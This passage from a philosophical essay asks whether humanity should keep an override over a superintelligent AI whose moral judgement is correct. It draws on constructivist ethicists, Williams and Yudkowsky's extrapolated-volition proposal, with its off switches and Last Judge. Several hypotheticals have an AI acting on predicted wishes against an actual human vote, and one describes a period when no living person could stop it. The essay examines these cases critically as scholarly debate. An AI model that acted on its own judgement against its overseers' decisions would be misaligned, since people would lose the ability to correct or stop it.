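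This seems to be the strongest argument from moral achievement for keeping the override, though it gives people no reason to use it. It also works only if they understand why the AI's decision is right. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that people regarded as superintelligent, and warns that people would come to defer blindly. If people let every decision stand because they felt unqualified to object, they would be no better placed than the vegetarian who took her friend's word, even though they had an override.

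### Overriding a decision that nobody understands

People might be unable to see why a decision was right. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI whose cognitive abilities exceed ours roughly as much as ours exceed an ant's. He argues that people would struggle to give such an AI sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them, because they would lack the concepts to understand many of its options. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer illustrates the problem with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

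In several of the memoirs, a fungus attacks the colonies. In one, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question is meaningful, because ants with that understanding would have to be quite different creatures.

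Conitzer doesn't discuss vetoes, but his example extends to them. Suppose the ants could block the antifungal, and did so because they disliked its smell. They would have judged the smell, but no ant would have decided that the colony should go without treatment, because no ant knows what treatment is. The veto would change what happened without making the outcome the ants' own work. Likewise, if humans overrode an AI's decision with as little idea of what it was about, the result would be no more their own work than if the AI had gone ahead.

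Humans, unlike ants, can notice that they don't understand something. A country could make it a policy to block any decision that nobody could explain to it. A woman who refuses to sign a contract in a language she can't read has made a judgement, even if the terms are excellent. The country would likewise have made its own judgement in refusing, though it would not have judged the decision's merits.

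But the woman refuses because the terms may be bad, whereas people facing a correct AI know the terms are good. They could only be refusing because they think living by decisions they understand is worth more than what they are giving up. Like the refusal of surgery by Groll's patient Bob, their refusal is a real judgement if they know roughly what is at stake, such as a longer life for everyone, but not if they cannot understand even that.

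How often this would happen depends on how far the AI's reasons are beyond human understanding. Conitzer considers whether even a superintelligent AI might be only somewhat ahead of people, who "could still usefully weigh in on decisions" with a lot of effort and help. He is sceptical, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and because after a century people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

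Ethics may be easier to follow than physics. People found it hard to accept that slavery was wrong, partly because many of them profited from it, but the reasons were never hard to understand. If an AI's moral discoveries were as easy to understand, people who overrode it would at least be expressing a judgement of their own, though a mistaken one. Discoveries about how to treat very different kinds of minds, or about what to do with a galaxy, might be hard to understand, more like quantum physics.

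Moral realism also gives people a reason to hand decisions over. Conitzer observes that if there are moral facts, people may feel more comfortable leaving themselves in a superintelligent AI's hands, because it is more likely than they are to discover what is right. He then asks whether they would accept its answer if the right thing were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Many people would want an override in that case, but probably because they wanted to survive, not because they wanted to work out what is right for themselves.

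### Achievement at other people's expense

A doctor might work out a diagnosis alone instead of asking a colleague, for the satisfaction of solving the case, while her patient gets sicker. If she succeeds, she may have achieved something intellectually, but hardly anyone would call it a moral achievement. A mountaineer can refuse a helicopter without harming anybody, and her climb is more impressive for it. Moral achievement is different because it includes caring properly about the people affected, and someone who lets them suffer so that she can be the one to help them doesn't.

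The same is true of peoples. Suppose a correct AI had been about to end the British slave trade in 1700, and Parliament had stopped it so that the British could one day end the trade themselves. Abolition in 1807 would then have been nothing to be proud of. If people use an override to earn moral credit and others are harmed as a result, they don't earn the credit. This objection doesn't depend on the enormous scale of the harm, since it also applies to the doctor, who has only one patient.

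A defender of override can answer that people may value moral achievement without making it their motive in each decision. Parents let teenagers learn to drive partly so that they become responsible adults, although this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk. Few people think the parents are sacrificing pedestrians to their children's development. Similarly, a society could keep a general power to override an AI, and accept some risk to others, because having that power helps its members become more responsible.

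That answer is reasonable when the risk is small and nobody knows in advance who will suffer. It doesn't help people who are about to block a particular decision they know is right, and who can see whom the delay will hurt. The case for achievement is much stronger when the people deciding would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. For example, a nation deciding whether to forgive an old enemy has the most to lose by choosing wrongly, and an AI couldn't forgive on its behalf.

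## Constructivism: whether human choice helps make values correct

If constructivism is right about some moral questions, human choices help make their answers correct, much as votes decide who wins an election. An AI couldn't know those answers before people chose. Most of the arguments so far have instead treated the right answer as already there, so that an AI might know it and people might miss it.

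For constructivists, the case for override depends heavily on whether moral truths are fixed by what people would accept or by what they actually accept. An AI might work out what people would accept, but if moral truths depend on actual acceptance, there are none to work out until people have accepted something.

### What people would choose

The modern debate began with John Rawls's *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), which presented his theory of justice as one kind of constructivism. In that theory, the principles of justice are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or religion. For example, someone who might turn out to be a slave wouldn't choose a society with slaves.

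Rawls wanted to help citizens who disagree deeply about morality. If each side claims to see the moral truth, it can only accuse the other of failing to see it, and the argument stalls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), he proposed a kind of objectivity in which nobody has privileged access to moral truth and everyone has equal standing in reasoning about what to do.

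This view is less of a problem for an AI that claims to know best than it sounds, because the choice behind the veil of ignorance is hypothetical. Rawls worked out what people would choose there by thinking about it, and an AI could do the same, perhaps with fewer mistakes. Citizens' equal standing may still be a reason not to let an AI rule them. But that reason, like Estlund's, concerns how citizens may treat one another, and they could accept it without being constructivists.

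The agreement in T. M. Scanlon's theory is hypothetical too. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. An AI could work out what people could reasonably reject without asking them, just as a host can work out that his guests would object to being woken at three in the morning.

Christine Korsgaard seems to offer more to a defender of override, because she thinks the moral law binds people only if they legislate it for themselves. She argues against realists who say that deception is wrong as a matter of independent fact. If a liar asks why that fact should have any authority over her, Korsgaard thinks realists can't answer, because they have assumed the authority they needed to explain. Her own explanation starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer,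 they need principles, and she argues that these must be universal, so that they could guide any rational agent. Their authority then comes from the agent's own reasoning.

But self-legislation in this sense doesn't require anyone to have decided anything. Korsgaard says people's "practical identities", such as being an artist, a citizen or somebody's lover, give them obligations if they endorse those identities on reflection. She argues that proper reflection also commits people to valuing humanity in everyone, because valuing anything presupposes valuing one's own capacity to value. One of her examples is a Mafioso, who is wrong even if he has never thought about it, because he can't justify his conduct on universal principles. An AI that followed Korsgaard's argument would know he should leave the Mafia before he knew it himself.

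A follower of Korsgaard could reply that people who merely obey an AI's moral law aren't acting autonomously, because they haven't made the law their own. This is a good objection to blind obedience, but people could make the law their own by thinking through the AI's reasons for it. Like gaining moral understanding, this doesn't require an override.

### Beth's chilli

Some critics think Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity fails, because the thing that makes value possible needn't be valuable itself. Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that values come from the standpoint of people who value things, but denies that reason leads everyone to the same values. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's definition, under which something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that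 person's other judgements about reasons.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, explains how this scrutiny works. Suppose you judge that you have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying is in fact the only way to do it. On Street's view, you have a reason to get on a plane even if you don't know that flying is the only way.

Cases where a person's judgements conflict are harder. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts. Street says the deeper judgement takes priority, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds the judgement and how central it is to her other values. So Beth presumably has conclusive reason not to eat the chilli.

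An AI that knew what was in the chilli, and how Beth's judgements fitted together, would know her reasons better than she did. In this respect Street's theory makes it easier to believe in an AI with superior moral judgement than realism does, because the AI would only have to study people and their circumstances. (The handout objects that the rule favouring deeper judgements is itself a claim about what people ought to do, and that Street hasn't constructed it from anything. If so, an AI would have to be right about that claim too.)

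Street also thinks normative truth is always relative to a particular practical point of view. If two peoples disagree at the deepest level, an AI could be right about what each has reason to do, but there might be no correct choice between them. An AI that chose would then be taking sides, and so would people who overrode it.

Street's theory allows an intrinsic reason for override. Someone whose deepest judgements include that people should govern themselves has a reason to want the last word, whatever the results, while someone who cares only about living well does not. An AI could work out which of them has this reason, so on her view the value of self-determination is among the facts about people that a fully correct AI would know.

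### Habermas and the need to ask

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks Kant was wrong to suppose that each person could test moral rules alone. People in modern societies have such different traditions that nobody can safely assume they know how a rule looks to everyone else. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, therefore replaces Kant's test with what he calls practical discourse, a discussion open to anyone with something relevant to contribute. Everyone in it has an equal chance to speak, means what they say, and may accept or reject a rule only on the strength of the arguments. A rule is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, how everyone following it would affect each person's interests and values.

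Habermas calls each person's yes or no "nonsubstitutable", meaning nobody else can supply it for her. He also thinks that when people agree after a proper discussion that a norm deserves recognition, their agreement helps to make it valid, so they partly discover the norm and partly construct it. Agreement doesn't do this in science. If astronomers agree that a comet will return in 2061, their agreement is at best a sign that it will, and has no effect on whether it does.

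If Habermas is right, an AI can't settle such norms by calculation alone. But his formula says that people *could* accept the norm, which sounds as hypothetical as Rawls's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* interprets him as describing a practice in which real people test norms together, then explains why that reading is hard to maintain. Nobody can hold a discussion with everyone a norm affects, since some of them haven't been born. Habermas therefore lets participants argue on behalf of absent people by imagining their points of view. Two people could then speak for all of humanity, and their conversation would differ little from one person's careful thinking. An AI might imagine the absent people's points of view better than either of them could.

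In an objection the encyclopedia also describes, Christopher McMahon argues that Habermas's view fails on either of two readings. Habermas might mean only that everybody's separate judgements agree. In that case an AI that knew people well could predict the agreement. Or he might mean that a norm becomes valid through one joint judgement by everybody. Then each person has to wait for everyone else before judging, and nobody has a reason to judge from her own perspective. Nobody could be criticised for breaking a norm either, because the norm would cease to be valid as soon as somebody deviated from it.

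Even if Habermas can answer McMahon, his theory is a poor fit for the case for override. His test requires acceptance by everyone concerned, whereas a majority or a government would probably hold the override. The islanders whose homes would flood wouldn't accept a vote to block an AI's carbon limits, so on his theory the vote couldn't make it right to leave emissions unlimited. The AI couldn't make its limits valid by decree either, but it might be entitled to join the discussion, since Habermas doesn't exclude any "subject capable of speech and action". It would then have to persuade people, as any other participant would.

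### Chang on choices where reasons run out

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, describes more precisely how a choice could make something right. In *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), she considers someone who has to choose between a career as a philosopher, which would be intellectually exciting, and a career as a lawyer, which would be financially secure. Neither career seems better for her overall. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but Chang thinks a small improvement shows that they aren't:

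1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career still isn't better than the philosophical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would have to be better than the philosophical one.
5. So the original careers aren't equally good.

Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they have very different qualities but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

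If the chooser doesn't know which career is better, a correct AI could tell her. Chang argues, however, that a choice can be hard even when ignorance isn't the cause. Suppose you are choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which one tastes better to you now. You are the authority on that, so you aren't missing any information, yet after tasting both you may still find that neither is better, even if somebody adds whipped cream to the pie. The example is more convincing for desserts than for careers, which involve many facts that nobody knows. But if options can be on a par at all, there is no obvious reason why careers couldn't be.

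Chang calls the reasons that come from outside us "given" reasons. When these are on a par, she thinks people can create new reasons by committing themselves. If the woman commits herself to philosophy for its intellectual excitement, she gives herself a new reason to pursue it, and she may now have most reason to be a philosopher. She could also drift into philosophy without committing to it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry. By committing to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with. If you only drift into living with him, he remains on a par with the other two.

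Reasons of this kind may not bind anyone very firmly, since Chang says a person can undo a commitment in the next moment if she can no longer put herself behind it. A sceptic might add that commitments only seem to create reasons, and that the real reasons to stay with Harry are ordinary ones that build up later, such as shared memories and a mortgage. But the argument about AI doesn't depend on commitments creating binding reasons, because picking either of two options that are on a par isn't a mistake.

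Chang applies this theory in a proposal for AI design. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people and doubts that any government could prevent it. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices. She argues that a machine may flip a coin between its options when it is merely uncertain, but that settling a hard choice this way is never intrinsically permissible.

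In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang added that a machine should present these choices to people because it can't commit on their behalf. She compared AI with well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor. Medicine is a good career, but a child who always follows such advice becomes the version of herself that her parents want.

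Chang also said in the interview that current AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and so force an answer to hard choices. That seems too strong for what language models write, since they readily tell a user that neither of two careers is better. It may be more accurate for AI agents that have to act alone. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once can't identify options that are incommensurable in this way. Wang also thinks that bringing in a human is not enough in many settings. For example, an AI that balances a power grid may have to choose between two districts before an engineer can respond.

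### How far people should change their own nature

Constructivists face a dilemma. Suppose scientists have developed a safe genetic change that would leave people's descendants unable to grieve for more than a few days. Supporters say it would prevent enormous suffering. Opponents say that people who couldn't grieve for long would love each other less deeply. An AI with excellent moral judgement is ready to act, and humanity is about to vote.

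On a hypothetical theory, the right answer is whatever people would conclude after a suitable procedure. The AI works through the procedure, finds that people would accept the change, and then watches them vote against it. According to the theory, the voters are mistaken about what they themselves would accept. They may still have reasons to keep an override, such as sovereignty or freedom from domination, but constructivism hasn't given them one. (Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed building an AI that acts on what humanity would want under better conditions, which takes a similar idea much further.)

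A constructivist might hope that the procedure is too complicated for anyone to predict. If people's conclusions depended on who spoke first, or on the weather during the debate, the AI might have to let them hold the debate. But in that case there may be no single conclusion that people would reach, and something other than the procedure would have to settle the matter.

The alternative is that the right answer depends on what people actually choose. Suppose that, once everyone has heard all the arguments, a life with long grief and a life without it are on a par. Then neither answer is correct before people choose. If the AI announces that the change is right and makes it without asking, it is claiming to know an answer that doesn't exist yet, not correcting an error. People who disagree with the AI on such a question are therefore not rejecting a correct judgment.

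The AI can't avoid this problem by predicting the vote, because a prediction isn't a choice. Even if it can tell that people are going to choose a life without grief, they haven't chosen it yet. Similarly, a registrar who knows that a couple will say "I do" can't marry them while they are asleep.

Most large questions probably have parts of each kind. An AI could know that the genetic change must not cause disease and that nobody should force it on an unwilling parent. People would then choose among the remaining options.

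But the people most affected by this choice wouldn't be making it. On Chang's theory, a commitment comes from a person's own will, so a woman's commitment to philosophy gives her a reason to be a philosopher but doesn't give her daughter one. It is therefore hard to see how the present generation's commitment to a life without grief could make that life best for its great-grandchildren. Habermas's theory has the same consequence, since the descendants are among those concerned. He opposed genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), partly because he feared that people whose parents had designed them couldn't see themselves as sole authors of their own lives. The idea that choosing makes an answer right works best when people choose their own way of life, but many of the decisions humanity might want to keep also affect how others live.

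### From open questions to a reason for override

Actual choice by itself limits what an AI can be right about, but the questions this leaves open don't give people an intrinsic reason to keep an override. An AI that judged correctly would leave those questions to people, just as it would leave them to choose between equally good ways of life, so people would need protection only from an AI that had made a mistake.

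Chang comes close to the further claim that the power to create reasons is valuable in itself. She argues that if people could only discover reasons and obey them, they would be slaves to their reasons, and that creating some reasons within limits gives them a freedom worth having. If that freedom has intrinsic value, people lose something whenever an AI settles a hard choice for them, even though neither option would have left them worse off than the other. But this reason to keep override comes from the value of freedom, and a person could accept it without believing that choices make anything correct.

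Constructivism bears more closely on override when we ask how a whole people could commit itself to anything. A person can commit to philosophy silently, but a people has to hold a vote, pass a law or sign a treaty, and it isn't clear that these amount to a commitment if somebody else may set the result aside. If a school council votes for green uniforms and the head teacher can still choose blue, the council has only made a recommendation. Humanity might similarly need the final say over hard choices to make them at all. It would also need to be able to change its mind, as individuals can, so a standing power to reverse decisions would suit it better than a single vote.

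This argument seems sound, but it covers only the choices that are open. The head teacher could rule out uniforms that are unsafe or too expensive and promise to accept the council's choice among the rest. Most people would then say the council had chosen the uniform, even though she could still break her promise. An AI could make humanity the same promise. Anyone who thinks the promise isn't enough is probably objecting to domination, and would have the same objection even if there were no open questions.

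Realists can accept most of this. On their view, a vote can't affect whether slavery is wrong, so human authorship doesn't help make a moral claim true. Authorship may still have value, as Enoch thinks, and people may gain moral understanding by working out the truth for themselves. A realist can also agree with Chang that some options are on a par, and treat this as an independent fact about them. She would then leave the same questions to human choice as a constructivist would. Adopting constructivism instead of realism therefore adds little to the case for override.

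### Making atrocities right by choosing them

The obvious objection to the idea that choices make things right is that people have chosen terrible things. If a legislature of slave owners votes for slavery, does slavery become right in that country?

Almost every constructivist denies that slave owners could make slavery right by choosing it. Korsgaard would treat the owners like the Mafioso, who can't justify what he does on universal principles. Scanlon can say that the slaves could reasonably reject any principle that allowed slavery. For Habermas, the slaves are among those who must agree, and no free discussion could get them to. Chang thinks commitments create reasons only within the limits set by given reasons. She objects to the Kantian view that if the will were the only source of reasons, people could will themselves reasons to murder.

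Street thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula could value other people's suffering above everything else, and that he would then have reasons to torture people for fun. People with ordinary values would still have every reason to stop him. But Street can't say he has made a mistake, and many philosophers regard this as a good reason to reject her theory.

The replies that avoid this result make it harder to base override on constructivism. They hold that slave owners can't make slavery right because of something the owners didn't choose, such as a requirement of reason or a fact about what slaves could reasonably reject. An AI could know about that requirement or fact. So as a theory gets better at ruling out atrocities, it leaves fewer questions to human choice and more that an AI could answer correctly.

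Habermas partly escapes this, because in his theory the victims' own refusal stops the owners. But that protection depends on the victims' ability to speak. Pigs, babies and people who haven't been born can't refuse anything in a practical discourse, so somebody has to speak for them. An AI with excellent judgement might do it better than the humans who benefit from ignoring them.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

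Bernard Williams asks whose point of view a correct judgement belongs to. In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*, he denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. People who feel insignificant because the universe is so large think they have failed a test, but he says there is no such test. Williams thinks it is enough that human beings are important to human beings. Someone who hears that people are in a burning building doesn't need to know anything else about them before sending help.

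Peter Singer and others call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams answers that "It's a human being" works as a reason on its own, whereas racists, when challenged, had to invent claims that their victims were inferior.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural autonomy leads to instability and injustice, so they intend to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate with the aliens on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams argues that the resisters would be making a genuine ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species. He thinks people rely on this loyalty all the time but seldom need to put it into words, because no other creature on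 Earth could make a rival appeal.

Williams next supposes that the aliens, after studying human history fairly and carefully, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this. But if they did, humans who had accepted the aliens' principles might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't one more prejudice. He writes that the only question left at this point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

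The aliens closely resemble an AI that judges better than people do, and Williams offers a reason to resist them that doesn't depend on finding a flaw in their reasoning. He would probably have doubted that anyone could be "fully correct" in the stipulated sense, and asked from whose point of view. He would say that there is no point of view outside human life from which to judge this. If the point of view is the human one, a fully correct AI would give loyalty to humanity the weight it deserves, and might never propose getting rid of anyone.

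Loyalty is a weak reason because bad causes can appeal to it too. White voters in a segregated town could also ask their neighbours which side they were on. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against several such criticisms by Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, and that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Williams admits that coercive rhetoric, lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. He also notices that people tend to approve of such loyalty in weak groups and disapprove of it in powerful ones. By that standard, humans would be more justified in appealing to loyalty against superior aliens than against chickens.

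Loyalty to humanity gives people a strong reason to stop an AI from wiping them out, and a fairly good reason to stop it from remaking them into something else. It gives them little reason to stop an AI from closing a cruel farm. Williams thinks concern for animals is part of a humane outlook, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. Loyalty to humanity is also different from wanting humanity to govern itself. A loyal human might be content if an AI kept the species safe and its cultures intact forever, even if no one had an override.

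The aliens who only want to manage people are a harder case than the ones who want to remove them, because they may be right about some of the things they would abolish. People can reasonably tell the aliens to leave a long period of mourning alone because it is their own way of living, but the people at the bottom of a caste system might well side with the aliens against it.

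## Extrapolated volition: acting on what humanity would want

An AI could try to respect human self-determination without letting humans overrule it, by doing what they would want if they understood more. The best-known plan of this kind is from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI first work out humanity's extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI should then act where enough people's extrapolated wishes agree.

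Some constructivists use idealised wishes like these to explain what makes moral claims true. Yudkowsky used them to choose a goal for an AI, which he hoped would leave humanity in charge of its own future.

### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks you for that box, but you know the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but Yudkowsky says there is also a sense in which Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

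Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. You could advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. You could also let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Several of these may get Fred the diamond, but he makes an informed choice only if you tell him or show him where it is.

Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, Fred should have the last word if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. Both reasons concern human failings, and Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to a powerful AI. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous but grants it because Fred angrily insists, and he thinks giving Fred such a genie is hardly better than shooting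 him.

The boxes illustrate only one way of extrapolating what someone wants. Yudkowsky's AI would ask what people would want if they:

1. **Knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
2. **Thought faster**, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler method and prefer it.
3. **Were more the people they wished they were.** Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of his volition.
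4. **Had grown up farther together.** People's views develop through contact with other people, so the AI shouldn't model each person as if she had reached her decisions alone in a padded cell.

The AI would also leave out any desire that a person wouldn't want it to take into account.

### When the AI should wait

Extrapolation doesn't always give a clear answer. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in a person's volition "spread". For example, there may be a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict. He calls self-contradiction "muddle", as when you wouldn't want a banana if you had one but would complain if you didn't.

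"Distance" is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find the answer incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious about promoting things than about preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but that it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%. (Later in the same paper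 he had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' design.)

If people's extrapolated wishes don't converge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. Yudkowsky doubts that a grand theory answers every moral question, so he expects people to find some answers "the hard way, by making the decision". They couldn't get these answers by asking what they would want after more thought if their future selves could only ask the same question. This is close to Chang's view that people can settle a hard choice only by committing themselves.

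Humanity would have real authority over these questions, since the AI wouldn't be entitled to answer them. But the AI would determine which questions these were. If it predicted that people's wishes on a question would converge, their current disagreement wouldn't be enough to reopen it.

### Keeping humanity in charge

Yudkowsky lists keeping humanity "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among his motives. One of his reasons is that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" whose job doesn't entitle them to a larger vote than anyone else.

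Yudkowsky tests this idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, so they would need advice that he could accept and that might still correct his deepest errors, such as not to trust his present self and to extrapolate from everyone in the world. Yudkowsky concludes that he himself should take the same advice.

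He therefore refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects humanity's extrapolated volition to add a bill of rights, but he leaves that decision to humanity.

Yudkowsky also thinks his plan avoids handing humanity's destiny to an "external god", even a humane one, because the AI's goals would come from human minds. (He would still prefer such a god to extinction.) He imagines the AI setting a few background rules, like laws of nature, which people could learn and use. It might change the rule that everybody grows old, for example, but it wouldn't manage the details of anyone's life.

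The AI's role is also supposed to shrink. People's actual decisions would count for something from the beginning, but a prediction that people would later be horrified could outweigh those decisions. As people became wiser, their decisions would match their volitions more closely, until they could simply vote. The AI would be like a good parent, who gives up authority as the child matures. But the law usually sets the age at which parents lose their authority, and Yudkowsky's AI would itself judge when people's votes were reliable enough to follow.

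Until then, he thinks the AI probably shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. It would have no moral authority, and nobody would have to adopt its conclusions. That would protect people from the kind of moral deference that troubles Hills. But they would also live with major decisions that nobody had justified to them, and Sparrow would say that power exercised this way isn't constrained by reason.

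### Steering wheels and off switches

Yudkowsky's plan includes several ways to stop the AI, but no standing override for the people living under it. He summarises the programmers' powers as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He reasons that if they altered a running AI because they disliked its findings about what people want, they would be taking over the world, but that anyone may decline to take part in a project, and stopping before the final launch would leave humanity no worse off.

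The programmers could then try another way of extrapolating, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far, since they could keep rejecting outcomes until one suited them.

They might also appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In 2004 Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether a safe design would need one.

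| Power | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Why it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| To abandon the project | The programmers | Until the final launch | They have no right to a permanent special role |
| To approve or reject the predicted outcome | The Last Judge | One decision before the launch | The judge is a final safety check, not a ruler |
| To change, replace or shut down the AI | Humanity's extrapolated volition, as the AI predicts it | From the launch onwards | People become wise enough to vote directly, or their volition chooses another system |
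| To vote directly | Living people | From the time their decisions match their volitions | Yudkowsky gives no end |

Between the launch and the start of direct voting, no living person could stop the AI. Yudkowsky says the rules would change if people screamed, or in advance if the AI predicted they would scream. But screaming would work by affecting the AI's estimate of what people want. People would be in the position of Groll's patient Carl, whose wishes can settle what happens only because someone else gives them enough weight.

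Yudkowsky worries that even a single veto before the launch might be too much, because it could let people today veto the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He thinks any good future would contain something horrifying to people today, so a judge who rejected whatever shocked her would block moral progress.

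Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page with Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, illustrates the same problem with ancient Greeks. If they looked at the future their AI was about to create, they might reject it because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused to look and had made a technical mistake, the AI might turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let out only the judge's yes or no, perhaps by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

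The Last Judge is there to catch a failed extrapolation, so the reason for having a judge is instrumental. If everyone knew that the AI had extrapolated correctly, the judge would have no such failure to catch and could do harm by refusing.

The worry about the past is a stronger objection to a Last Judge than to a standing override. A judge at the launch decides for everyone who comes later, while a standing override passes from each generation to the next. The Americans of 2000 would have held it in 2000, and interracial marriage didn't horrify most of them. A standing override could still delay progress if an AI was ready to change things faster than people's views could change, but the people delaying it would be those alive at the time.

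### Samantha Atkins and the gift from outside

Yudkowsky ends the paper by answering people's questions. Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself until it could solve its own problems. She thought the AI, whether or not it was like a parent, would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI would give humanity a breathing space to grow up. He guessed that people would want it to provide emergency first aid, not to do humanity's work or decide its future. He also counted the AI's help as humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level", because the programmers and donors were human and intended the AI to fix things.

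The point about first aid is persuasive. A man whose daughter is drowning doesn't insist on rescuing her himself, and a species close to extinction has no better reason to refuse help.

The claim that humanity would be solving its own problems is weaker. If one villager secretly pays off everyone's debts, the village hasn't solved its money problems, even though the villager belongs to it. Yudkowsky also says that programmers have no right to act as humanity's rulers, so it is odd to count their intentions as humanity's achievement. By Donahue's standard, a few engineers and donors would have a record of moral achievement, and the rest of humanity would play very little part in it until direct voting began.

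### Whether "you would have agreed" is enough

Suppose Yudkowsky's AI predicts that nearly everyone would be glad to stop ageing if they thought about it for a few decades. It announces that it can end ageing, and humanity votes against the idea, mainly because people fear overcrowding that the AI knows won't happen. The AI ends ageing anyway, because people would have agreed if they had known more.

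The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind in *The Original Position* (1973), where he criticised Rawls's appeal to the principles that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

In one of his examples, two people are playing poker when they find that a card is missing. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in any hand with a card missing, but this only draws attention to how fair and sensible that rule is. If the second player can show that the rule isn't fair, his hypothetical agreement adds nothing. Similarly, an AI might point out that people would have more time with those they love if they didn't age. That may be a good reason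 to end ageing, but the AI can't add that people have authorised it to do so.

Another of Ronald Dworkin's examples is easier for Yudkowsky to answer. A man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday if asked, but on Tuesday he learned that it was valuable. A court clearly shouldn't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, because that would hold him to a price he would have accepted only in ignorance. Yudkowsky's AI would instead act on what people would accept if they were well informed.

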